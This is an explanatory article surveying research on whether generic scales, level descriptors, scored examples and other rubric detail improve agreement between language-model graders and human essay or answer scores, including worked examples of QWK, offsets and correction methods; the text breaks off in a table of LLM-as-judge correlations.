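# How Detailed Should a Rubric Be? Generic Scales and Criterion-Specific Descriptors in Grading by Language and Vision-Language Models

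## What a scoring rubric contains and how agreement with human graders is measured

A scoring rubric is a set of written instructions for what a grader should look for in a piece of work and how to score it. Schools and examination boards use rubrics so that different teachers grade alike. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now grade from rubrics too, as do vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text. Teachers and researchers use these models to mark student work and to compare the output of other models. Developers also use the scores as rewards in training, to push a model towards better answers. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey this practice in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*.

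Whoever writes the rubric has to decide how much to spell out. Take an essay on whether cities should make public transport free, and a single criterion, organization. The instruction could be a bare scale:

- Score the essay's organization from 1 to 5.

It could add a short definition:

- Score the essay's organization from 1 to 5. Organization means the order of the points and the way each paragraph leads to the next.

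Or it could describe every score:

- 5: Each paragraph makes one point, the points build on each other, and the conclusion follows from them.
- 4: The order is clear, but one paragraph is out of place or one link is missing.
- 3: The essay has an introduction, a body and a conclusion, but the points in the body could swap places without loss.
- 2: Points that belong together turn up in different paragraphs.
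- 1: A reader cannot follow any order.

The bare scale leaves the grader to decide what organization means and where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. The definition settles only what organization means. The descriptions partly settle both, though applying "one link is missing" still takes judgement. A model might also match the descriptions' wording without weighing the essay.

Researchers test a similar range of detail. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four LLMs score essays by learners of English. The only scoring guidance in one prompt was "Rate the response on a scale of 0 to 5." A second prompt contained a 78-word rubric with one line per score, which Yoshida had condensed from the 375-word rubric in the third.

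### Five kinds of added detail

Lengthening a rubric from 78 words to 375 adds one kind of detail. Studies use "detailed" to describe at least five different changes to a rubric, and there is no reason to expect all of them to have the same effect.

Level descriptors, the sentences in the last version above, describe what an essay must show to earn each score. They are meant to fix the boundaries between scores. Words such as "good" and "excellent" put the scores in order, but graders must set the boundaries by their own standards.

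Splitting replaces one overall score with several, say for organization, evidence and language. It does not require level descriptors. The rubric in *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* (2026), a study of short answers by dental students, has four domains with three items each, each scored from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent"). Splitting also means that someone has to decide how to combine the separate scores into a grade.

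Question-specific content describes what a good answer to one question contains. For the transport essay, it might be "says who would pay for the lost fares", and for a physics problem, "states conservation of energy". Unlike a descriptor of good organization, this detail supplies knowledge that the grader may lack.

A reference answer, a correct or model answer placed beside the rubric, also supplies knowledge. The grader must still work out which parts of it earn credit and which other answers would be equally right.

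Scored examples are earlier answers with the scores human graders gave them. They show a grader how the standard is applied, for example how weak an essay can be and still get a 3.

Real rubrics mix these features, so comparisons between them can mislead. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used two sets of rubrics for the same school essays. The rubrics for a single overall score came with 10 to 18 scored examples, while the rubrics for separate criteria came with none. Comparing them directly would test the effects of splitting the score and providing examples at the same time, so the team also ran versions in which both had three examples. Their other dataset, InfoBench, contains LLM answers to written instructions. Experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on a general scale, then answered yes/no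 questions written for that specific instruction. The two methods differ in the number of judgements, the content of the rubric and the length of the scale.

Huynh and colleagues borrow two distinctions between rubrics from a 2013 book by Susan Brookhart, a specialist in classroom assessment. With a holistic rubric, the grader applies all the criteria together and gives one score, while with an analytic rubric, the grader applies each criterion separately. A general rubric can be used for many tasks, and a task-specific rubric for only one. A rubric can be classified in both ways, so Yoshida's 78-word rubric is holistic and general, and the yes/no questions in InfoBench are analytic and task-specific. Chen and colleagues add a third level of detail, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a single yes/no proposition.

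Brookhart defines a rubric as "coherent sets of criteria" plus descriptions of performance at each level, so a bare scale from 1 to 5 would not count as one. Since every rubric has level descriptors under this definition, neither of her distinctions concerns them. Research on model graders uses the word more loosely. Huynh and colleagues, for example, apply it to the scoring guidelines and instructions given to any rater, human or automated.

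Whether an analytic or holistic rubric is better depends partly on its use. In its guide to writing rubrics, the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) considers analytic rubrics often more accurate for judging individual students, and holistic rubrics easier and cheaper for large assessments that report on whole populations.

### Measuring agreement

To find out whether a change to a rubric helps, researchers compare the model's scores with human scores on the same answers. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) distinguishes consensus, meaning that two graders give the same score, from consistency, meaning that their scores rise and fall together. A strict grader and a lenient one can be perfectly consistent with each other even if they never give the same score.

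Correlation coefficients measure consistency. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same with ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau measures how often both graders put the same answer ahead when answers are compared in pairs. All three have a maximum of 1 and are near 0 when the scores are unrelated.

Two simpler measures are computed directly from the scores. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the model's score and the human's, regardless of which is higher. The offset is the average amount by which the model scores above or below the humans, with differences in opposite directions cancelling out.

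The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variation between answers with the variation between graders of the same answer. It has several versions, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless the version is reported. A grader who is always a point too strict lowers an absolute-agreement ICC but not a consistency ICC. Some versions measure the reliability of a single grader's scores, and others measure the reliability of the average of several graders' scores.

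Essay-scoring studies mostly report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement on an ordered scale, corrects for chance and punishes large disagreements more than small ones. For a scale with k scores,

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)².

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers to which the human gave score i and the model gave score j. Eᵢⱼ is the human's share of i times the model's share of j, which is the share expected if the two graders' scores were paired at random. The weight wᵢⱼ grows with the square of the difference between i and j, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. QWK is 1 for identical scores, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

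Suppose humans give four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gives the same essays 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model ranks the essays correctly but scores each one point low, so every correlation is 1 and the average squared gap is also 1. Pairing each of the four human scores with each of the four model scores gives sixteen combinations, whose squared gaps add up to 56, an average of 3.5. The factor (k − 1)² cancels, and QWK = 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71. The ICC for a single grader is 1 in the consistency version, which ignores the one-point difference, and about 0.77 in the absolute-agreement version, which counts it.

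Two other imaginary models, scoring the same four essays, show what else can go wrong.

| Model's scores (humans: 2, 3, 4, 5) | Offset | Mean absolute error | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (too strict) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3, 2, 5, 4 (neighbours swapped) | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 3, 3, 4, 4 (scale compressed) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

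The strict model and the one that swaps neighbours have the same mean absolute error, but only the strict model ranks the essays perfectly. The compressed model has half the strict model's mean absolute error but a lower QWK, because its scores cover only a small part of the scale.

QWK equals twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared offset. An offset therefore lowers QWK more when the answers are close in quality. If the humans had given 3, 3, 4, 4 and the model 2, 2, 3, 3, the model would still be one point too strict on every answer, but QWK would drop from 0.71 to 0.33. QWK on one set of essays therefore does not reliably predict QWK on another.

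Changing a rubric can shift the offset without changing the ranking. For example, a descriptor that reserves the top score for flawless work may lower every score by a point. A new criterion may instead reorder the essays while the average stays the same. An offset is easier to correct than a wrong ranking. A teacher who has graded a few dozen of the essays by hand can estimate the offset and adjust every score by that amount, but this adjustment can't correct the order. A constant offset cancels out when a grader compares two models' answers, but it can affect whether a student reaches a fixed pass mark, such as 3.

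Huynh and colleagues chose Kendall's tau, which compares only rankings, because model graders shift and compress scales relative to humans. Their results therefore cannot show whether a rubric brought the model's average score closer to the humans'. Yoshida used QWK, which depends on both ranking and score level, but also tabulated the scores the models gave to essays at each human score level. One model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave higher scores as the rubric became more detailed and moved away from the experts. QWK alone would have shown that agreement fell, but not that the model's scores rose.

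Measured agreement also depends on how scores are converted between scales. The human scores in Yoshida's dataset have only three levels, so the study converted model scores above 3 to "high", 3 to "medium" and anything lower to "low". With this conversion, a model score that rises from 4 to 5 stays "high", while one that rises from 3 to 4 moves from "medium" to "high".

### What rubrics do for human graders

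The expectation that detail helps comes from research on human graders. Yoshida writes that rubrics can improve the reliability of grading (whether scores are repeatable) and its validity (whether scores measure what they should), and cites such research, including a much-cited 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby. *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) cites the same review for the finding that teachers grade more reliably with a rubric than without one.

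*Diagnostic assessment of writing* (Knoch, 2009) is probably the most direct test of level descriptors with human raters. Ten trained raters scored essays in academic English with two scales, one with the less specific descriptors common in proficiency tests and one with detailed descriptors that Knoch had built from an analysis of real scripts. Reliability was substantially higher with the detailed descriptors. But the content of the two scales also came from different sources, so the added detail may not explain the whole improvement.

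A smaller result from dentistry is consistent with this. In *Reliability of a Novel Grid-Based Dental Rubric as an Effective Assessment Tool* (2026), examiners graded students' tooth preparations twice. The two examiners who used a rubric agreed with their own earlier scores at ICCs of 0.57 and 0.60, compared with 0.27 and 0.40 for the two who graded in the traditional way. Because each method was used by different people, differences between the examiners may explain some of the gap.

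Results from other studies are mixed. Reddy and Andrade describe one study in which two raters scored 100 student speeches with a consistency of 0.96, and another in which 25 raters scored 75 pieces of work on information literacy with a kappa of 0.41, below the usual standard of 0.70. Training often seems to explain the difference between good and bad results. In an assessment of medical graduates' notes on patients, disagreement between raters accounted for 76% of the variance in a pilot. After the organizers doubled the training time, the figure fell to 12%.

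An experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn gives reason to doubt that a rubric works by itself. More than 300 students, many of them practising teachers, graded an essay on economic globalization out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. Some graded a fluent essay that did not answer the question, while others graded one that answered it fully but contained 20 planted errors of spelling, grammar and structure. The rubric had five criteria and gave only 10 of the 100 points to writing mechanics, so the second essay should have scored much higher.

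With the rubric, average scores fell by 9 to 14 points in all four groups of graders. The rubric was supposed to narrow the spread of scores for the same essay, but the spread grew in every group, in one of them from a standard deviation of 10.5 to 15.1. Education students scored the fluent essay that did not answer the question above the other essay both without the rubric (79.6 to 72.8) and with it (68.0 to 58.5). Graders using the rubric gave the fluent essay an average of 8.65 points out of 15 for citing sources, although it cited none.

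Everybody graded without the rubric first, so a second reading may account for part of the drop. The graders also had no training with this rubric and complained that it was too broad. Rezaei and Lovorn concluded that a rubric needs to be analytic, specific to its topic and accompanied by examples, which are three of the five kinds of detail. An LLM that has not been fine-tuned on graded work is in a similar position to these students, because it gets no calibration session and can learn about the standard only from the prompt.

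### Human agreement as a reference point

Researchers evaluate model graders against human scores, which contain errors themselves. Suppose two teachers' scores correlate at 0.64 and differ only because each teacher makes random errors around the score that each essay deserves. A grader who made no errors would correlate with either teacher at only 0.80, the square root of 0.64, because the teacher's errors would remain. The same grader would correlate with the average of the two teachers' scores at about 0.88, because averaging reduces their errors. A model can therefore agree with the average of several humans more closely than two humans agree with each other without being a better grader than they are.

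Averaging the scores of more people gives a more reliable reference score. *Better Together*, a study of a rubric for the quality of intelligence reports, found an ICC of 0.50 for the average of two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for fifteen. Few studies of model graders have the resources for fifteen raters. In *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts*, three experts attended a calibration workshop and then independently scored all 2,358 answers. They met to agree on a score wherever they differed by more than one point, and the study used the mean of their scores for the other answers. Their ICC was 0.84.

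Agreement also varies with the criterion. In *Where Student Teachers Struggle* (2026), two trained raters reached an ICC of 0.87 on the organization of short argumentative essays and 0.76 on audience awareness, although the confidence intervals overlap. If a model does worse on audience awareness, the human scores may be part of the reason. Huynh and colleagues found more generally that models agree significantly more with humans where humans agree more with each other. A fair test of two rubrics therefore needs the same answers and the same human scores for both.

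Human graders can also disagree systematically. Reddy and Andrade report that when raters from two universities applied the same rubric to the same literature reviews, those from one university consistently gave higher scores. A model's offset from the human scores would therefore have depended on which university's raters were used.

Published benchmarks for human agreement need the same care. Yoshida judges a QWK of around 0.6 too low for practical use because experts typically agree with each other at 0.8 to 0.9. That range comes from an earlier study of different essays scored on a different scale. How well the experts agreed on Yoshida's own three-level scores is unknown, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.8 is only a rough guide to how far the models fell short.

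## Experiments that add or remove level descriptions in essay scoring

The cleanest test of level descriptors changes only the text that describes the scores. Yoshida's comparison of a 375-word rubric, a 78-word rubric and a bare scale comes close. It used all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11, a public collection from an exam for learners of English, and four models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B Instruct.

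Three of the models scored essays about as well with the short rubric as with the long one. Claude and Llama agreed with the experts more when given the long rubric, but by less than 0.01 QWK, which was statistically significant only because there were so many essays. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference between the two. All three did significantly better with either rubric than with the bare scale. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse with more detail.

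Two features of the experiment may make detail look less useful than it is. The human scores had only three levels, so the results could not show whether the long rubric helped a model distinguish a 5 from a 4. The bare prompt also partly conveyed the standard, because it identified the texts as responses to a high-stakes exam for second-language learners.

A follow-up suggests that the rubric matters more when human raters use a finer scale. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) compared an official rubric, a simplified version and a single sentence asking for a score. On 1,100 TOEFL11 essays, the three gave QWKs of 0.58, 0.59 and 0.57. On 179 American school essays from the ASAP dataset, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6, they gave 0.26, 0.33 and 0.17. The team tested five models but does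 not say which produced these figures. The simplified version may have beaten the official rubric on the school essays by chance, given how few essays there were.

### One overall score and several criteria

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports a similar comparison on three datasets. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by learners of English, with separate scores for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. DREsS has 8,487 essays, also by learners of English, with separate scores for content, organization and language.

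The short prompt named the criteria and gave a scale from "Poor" to "Excellent", or for ASAP 2.0 from "minimum" to "maximum". The long prompt contained the full rubric, with its descriptions of what each score requires. The team tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. These are the results for three of them:

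| Dataset | Model | QWK, bare scale | QWK, level descriptors | Offset, bare scale | Offset, level descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (one overall score) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 | 0.592 | −0.62 | −0.34 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.117 | 0.299 | −1.47 | −0.68 |
| ELLIPSE (six criteria) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.321 | 0.235 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.201 | 0.214 | −1.06 | −1.04 |
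| | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.070 | 0.100 | −1.57 | −1.49 |
| DREsS (three criteria) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.414 | 0.394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.371 | 0.342 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.091 | 0.074 | −1.33 | −1.49 |

With level descriptors, all five models improved on ASAP 2.0 and got worse on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, the two smaller Llama models got worse, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-OSS 120B improved slightly, and GPT-OSS 20B stayed at 0.078. Kucia and colleagues conclude that long descriptions help when a model gives one overall score and generally hurt when it scores several criteria.

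In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, QWK rose when the descriptors brought the model's average score closer to the human average and fell when they moved it further away. In the other, GPT-OSS 20B on ELLIPSE, the average moved closer but QWK did not change. This pattern suggests a simpler explanation, that the descriptors mainly changed how harshly the models scored and had little effect on how they ranked the essays.

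For Llama 3.1 70B, the published figures allow a check. Pearson's correlation follows from QWK, the offset and the spread of the scores:

r = QWK × (sₕ² + sₘ² + d²) / (2sₕsₘ)

Here sₕ and sₘ are the standard deviations of the human and model scores, and d is the offset. On ASAP 2.0 the correlation is about 0.62 with the bare scale and 0.61 with the descriptors. On ELLIPSE the average over the six criteria is 0.51 with the bare scale and 0.50 with the descriptors, and on DREsS it is 0.47 with both. These values are approximate because the published figures are averages over two parts of each dataset, but they don't suggest that the descriptors made Llama better or worse at telling strong essays from weak ones.

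Cohesion, one of the ELLIPSE criteria, is the clearest case. Llama's QWK on it fell from 0.566 to 0.412, the largest drop on any criterion. The correlation barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.59, but the offset grew from −0.12 to −0.55. The gain on ASAP 2.0 has a similar cause. The offset almost disappeared, and the standard deviation of Llama's scores rose from 0.72 to 0.91, closer to the humans' 1.01.

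The descriptors may also have kept Llama to whole-number scores. With the bare prompt, only 17.4% of its scores on ASAP 2.0 matched the human score exactly, and its mean absolute error was 0.73. Whole-number scores alone could not produce both figures, so Llama must have given some fractional scores, although the prompt asked for steps of 1. With the descriptors, 47.1% of its scores matched exactly.

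Llama graded grammar and related criteria most harshly. With the bare scale, it scored grammar and conventions more than a point below the human raters on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 below. On DREsS, it scored language half a point too low and content slightly too high. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model concentrates on formal correctness, while human raters forgive errors that leave the message clear. They add that their prompts didn't include any information about the writers, so the models may have held learners to the standard of native speakers. Adding descriptors barely narrowed the gap with human raters for grammar (−1.04 to −0.95) and conventions (−1.05 to −1.03), and widened it for phraseology (−0.74 to −1.07).

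Rewording a rubric can change how harshly a model grades, even when the amount of detail stays the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 ASAP essays. On the ENEM scale of 0 to 1,000, the models' offsets ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below, though their correlations with those scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Sunkavalli then paraphrased the rubrics and ranked the models by harshness again. The old and new rankings agreed well for the Portuguese rubric (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but only moderately for the English one (0.56). Kucia and colleagues tested one wording of each prompt, so some of the shifts they found may come from particular phrases in the rubrics rather than the amount of description.

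### Correcting the offset with a few human scores

If most of the difference between two rubrics is an offset, a teacher can remove it with a small human-scored sample, without rewriting either rubric. Kucia and colleagues recommend doing this separately for each criterion. According to the QWK formula, setting the offsets to zero would raise Llama 3.1 70B's average QWK on ELLIPSE from 0.321 to about 0.50 with the bare scale, and from 0.235 to about 0.47 with the descriptors. The gap between the two prompts would shrink from 0.09 to 0.03. These estimates assume that the teacher knows each offset exactly, and they ignore rounding and the limits of the scale.

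To find how many essays are needed to detect an offset, the team enlarged the sample five essays at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the offset excluded zero. On ELLIPSE, five essays were enough for nearly every combination of model, prompt and criterion. On ASAP 2.0 the median was ten, but a tenth of the combinations needed about 175 or more. Estimating an offset precisely takes more essays than detecting it. Llama's errors on grammar have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so an estimate of the offset from five essays would typically be off by almost 0.3 points.

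Kucia and colleagues did not test the correction on new essays, but Sunkavalli did, using the ENEM scores. Sunkavalli measured root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between model and human scores. Without correction, the models' average RMSE was 191 points out of 1,000. Subtracting an offset estimated from 10 essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Ten essays were therefore enough to achieve most of the reduction, but most of the error remained even with 100.

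The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction it wrongly failed 10%, but wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%.

Shifting every score by a constant cannot correct a model that bunches its scores in the middle of the scale. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found this bunching in all 18 open-weight models they tested on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0. Every model had the official rubric, with a descriptor for each of the six scores. The results for the two GPT-OSS models (0.317 and 0.268) were close to those of Kucia and colleagues (0.299 and 0.261). Even with the descriptors, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans had scored 6, and 2.15 to those humans had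 scored 1. Raising every score would reduce the errors on the best essays but increase them on the worst. Kimi-K2.6 had an offset of only −0.01, yet its QWK was 0.493.

Rangel and Davalos also tried a more flexible correction, using 100 human-scored essays to set where each score begins on the model's scale. For the best single model, this lowered QWK on the remaining essays from 0.575 to 0.538, because a model that gives only whole scores leaves few places to put the boundaries. Averaging the three best models' scores before the correction gave a QWK of 0.621, and adding essay length gave 0.758. But length alone reached 0.688, so much of that improvement comes from imitating the human raters' tendency to give longer essays higher scores. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the decision matters.

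The strongest models may need less correction. With the rubric alone, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734 on the first 50 essays, about the same as the 0.745 reported for pairs of human raters on this dataset. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 is 0.588 to 0.853. Rangel and Davalos did not test a scale without descriptors, so it is unclear how much the descriptors contributed.

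### Rubric detail compared with other changes to the prompt

A prompt for scoring essays contains more than a rubric, and the other parts can matter as much. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, varied three parts at once for 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities:

- Rubric detail: no rubric, a summary of what each grade band requires, or the full rubric with level descriptors for each criterion.
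- Information about grades: none, the usual distribution of grades, or the distribution plus a warning that LLMs bunch their scores near the mean.
- Procedure: give a score directly, assess three aspects of the essay before giving an overall score, or choose a grade band and weigh the evidence for and against it.

All combinations of these make 27 prompts. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored every essay with every prompt, and the team calculated the RMSE for each prompt on the British percentage scale.

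Rubric detail explained 57% of the variance in Gemini's RMSE across 27 prompts. Nine prompts had no rubric, nine had a summary and nine had the full rubric, and the 57% is the share of the variance due to differences between the three groups' average RMSEs. The rest comes from other parts of the prompt, combinations of parts, and noise.

The percentage doesn't measure how large the differences between prompts were or show which level of detail worked best. When Corsi and colleagues analysed the scores of individual essays instead, rubric detail accounted for only 1.5% of the variance for Gemini, because most of the variation in scores comes from the essays. The 57% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 78%.

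Rubric detail had no significant effect for the other two models. The scoring procedure explained 35% of the variance for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude Opus 4.6, and information about grades explained another 24% for Claude. The experiment had only nine prompts at each level of detail, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Even Gemini did not always score more accurately with a more detailed rubric. At one university, Gemini with the full rubric was the most accurate combination of model and prompt, with an RMSE of 5.84, compared with 6.95 for giving every essay the average mark. At another, it was the least accurate combination, with an RMSE of 13.89, compared with 11.44 for the average mark. At the third, Gemini did best without any rubric. The prompts also differed in the information they gave about grades, so the rubric may not explain these differences.

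Corsi and colleagues chose the best and worst combinations using the same essays they used to report the errors, about 50 from each university. Some combinations will have done well or badly by luck, so the gap between best and worst would probably be smaller on new essays. The team has kept 611 essays aside to test this. RMSE also depends on both how harsh or lenient the marks are overall and how well they rank the essays. The team notes that a prompt that shifts every essay's mark by two or three points would change the RMSE noticeably, so Gemini's sensitivity to the rubric could again be largely a change in how harshly it marks.

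### Generic descriptions with scored examples

The best evidence that level descriptors help when a model scores separate criteria comes from a study mainly about interviews. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026; a different team from Huynh, Shelby and colleagues) presents a method for scoring applicants to healthcare courses on qualities such as empathy, and also tests it on two sets of ASAP essays, set 7 about patience and set 8 about laughter. Llama 4 Maverick scored each criterion in a separate call, with three examples that human raters had scored low, medium and high.

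The team then replaced ASAP's level descriptors with generic ones that fit any criterion, such as "The response demonstrates a weak command of this trait". Average QWK fell from 0.638 to 0.561 on set 7 and from 0.663 to 0.543 on set 8. On set 8, the largest drops were in organization (from 0.638 to 0.450) and ideas (from 0.694 to 0.515). QWK for conventions fell much less on set 8 and rose slightly on set 7, from 0.615 to 0.639. Specific descriptors probably help a model less in recognizing correct punctuation than in judging how well a student has developed an idea.

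The scored examples mattered at least as much as the descriptors. With the original rubric restored and the examples removed, QWK was 0.508 on set 7 and 0.503 on set 8. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and the experiment used only one model. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood describe the ASAP rubrics as specific to each essay question, so the generic version may have lacked some question-specific content as well as the level descriptors.

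### Why detail helps in some experiments and hurts in others

Yoshida suggests that prompt length may explain the decline of Gemini 1.5 Flash, since some models reason less well with long prompts. But the longest prompts averaged only about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), including the essay, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini showed no decline with prompts of similar length. Length also cannot explain why long rubrics helped all five of Kucia's models on ASAP 2.0 and hurt all five on DREsS.

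In *Learning to Grade Efficiently*, Manakina and Bogdanov (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score essays from IELTS, another exam for learners of English. Removing the descriptions of the criteria raised agreement (QWK) from 0.485 to 0.566 while reducing token use by only 6%, from 7,862 to 7,402. If the descriptions lowered agreement, their content was a more likely cause than their length.

Longer rubrics can also work well if their content fits the human scores. Harada and colleagues had models revise their own rubrics. A model scored ten essays and explained its scores, then received the human scores and proposed a new rubric. The program kept the new version only if it raised QWK on a separate set of 100 essays, and repeated the process ten times. Starting from the single sentence, this process produced rubrics with explicit rules for when to give each score. With these rubrics, the models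 reached a QWK of 0.48 on the ASAP essays and 0.64 on TOEFL11, compared with 0.26 and 0.58 with the official rubrics. The method needs 200 human-scored essays, and it may have worked partly by correcting the models' tendency to score too harshly.

Kucia and colleagues suggest instead that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with each other when a model applies them all at once. The results for Llama 3.1 70B fit this explanation, because the descriptors lowered its QWK by 0.086 with six criteria and by only 0.020 with three. But for Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-OSS 120B, QWK rose with six criteria and fell with three. Interference should also make it harder to tell good essays from bad ones on each criterion, but the correlations for Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed.

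Experiments that score one criterion at a time have conflicting results. The best-performing version of Manakina and Bogdanov's prompt used a separate call for each criterion, and adding descriptions still lowered agreement. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood also used separate calls, but level descriptors raised agreement. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Manakina and Bogdanov's IELTS descriptions defined the criteria ("How relevant the candidate's ideas are to the task") and did not describe each score. The IELTS result is also less certain, because a program assigned essays to prompts according to how well each prompt had done so far, so the figures with and without descriptions may come from different essays.

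Scoring several criteria together does increase halo, the tendency for separate scores to reflect one overall impression of an essay. Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in its own call cut halo by half, but this does not show whether descriptors make halo worse. Testing that would require scoring the same essays with and without descriptors, both one criterion at a time and all together, and none of these teams did so. Kucia's datasets cannot answer this question either, because the essays with one overall score came from American school students and those with several scores came from learners of English.

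Manakina and Bogdanov suggest that LLMs have already absorbed the norms of academic writing from their training data, so descriptions add little. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for such knowledge inside 25 small models, the largest with about 10 billion parameters. These were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The team gave the models 75 responses from a Taiwanese test of academic English. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, when it was about to write a score. They then tested whether a simple statistical model could predict the human score from these activations.

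For the longest writing task, the predictions from the best layer of each model explained on average 77% of the variance in human scores. The models' own scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with the human scores across all three tasks. The models therefore held information about essay quality that their own scores did not fully reflect.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models treat criteria separately. They compared good essays with versions that another LLM had spoiled on one criterion, and took the average difference in activations as the direction for that criterion. They then added these directions to a model's activations while it scored a spoiled essay. Adding the grammar direction to an essay with bad grammar raised its score barely more than adding the vocabulary direction. Across all criteria, the matching direction's advantage was about 2% of the effect. If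 larger, instruction-trained models work the same way, detailed descriptors for six criteria might mostly push one general judgement up or down, as they seem to have done with Llama 3.1 70B. But the models in this experiment were weak graders, and none reached a correlation of 0.8 with the human scores.

If models have a general sense of essay quality, that would explain why they can rank essays about as well with a bare scale as with a full rubric. But with that sense alone, a model can't place the boundary between a 3 and a 4 where a particular exam board does. This may be why a short rubric was enough to improve three of Yoshida's four models and almost doubled QWK on the ASAP essays in the follow-up.

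The result for Llama 4 Maverick fits this explanation least well. Its three scored examples already indicated roughly where the human raters set their standard, yet ASAP's own descriptors still added 0.08 to 0.12 QWK over generic ones. The gains on ideas and organization suggest that those descriptors supplied information about what the raters valued in these essays that the model would not have applied without them.

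## Experiments on grading AI-written answers with bare and described scales

Developers who compare language models often have another model score the answers. These include summaries, stories, chat replies and solutions to mathematics problems, so the criteria vary far more than in essay scoring. Two studies tested how much detail about the criteria a model grader needs, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) found that detailed instructions brought model scores only slightly closer to human ones. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found that score descriptions and reference answers were both crucial.

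### Adding instructions step by step

Murugadoss and colleagues at Microsoft wrote three prompts with increasing detail. The generic prompt asked for a rating of a response's quality from "1 (bad)" to "5 (very good)". The second added the name of a criterion, such as logicality, without defining it. The most detailed prompt defined the criterion and described every score. For the logicality of a story, a 1 meant that the story "is full of absurd things", and a 5 meant that it complied totally with common sense. None of the prompts contained a reference answer.

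The texts came from eight public datasets, mostly of AI-written summaries, stories and solutions to problems. People had already scored the texts on a total of 34 criteria. According to the 2024 version of *Evaluating the Evaluator*, each model scored every text 20 times, and the team averaged the scores.

For comparison, the team also rated each text without any prompt, by its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words of a text. For a text of N tokens,

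perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the task and all the earlier tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and better predictions bring it closer to 1. Perplexity contains no information about the criterion. If it matches human scores as well as a prompted score does, the prompted score may depend less on the instructions than on how closely a text resembles the model's training data.

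These are the average Pearson correlations with human scores:

| Model | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Criterion and scores described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
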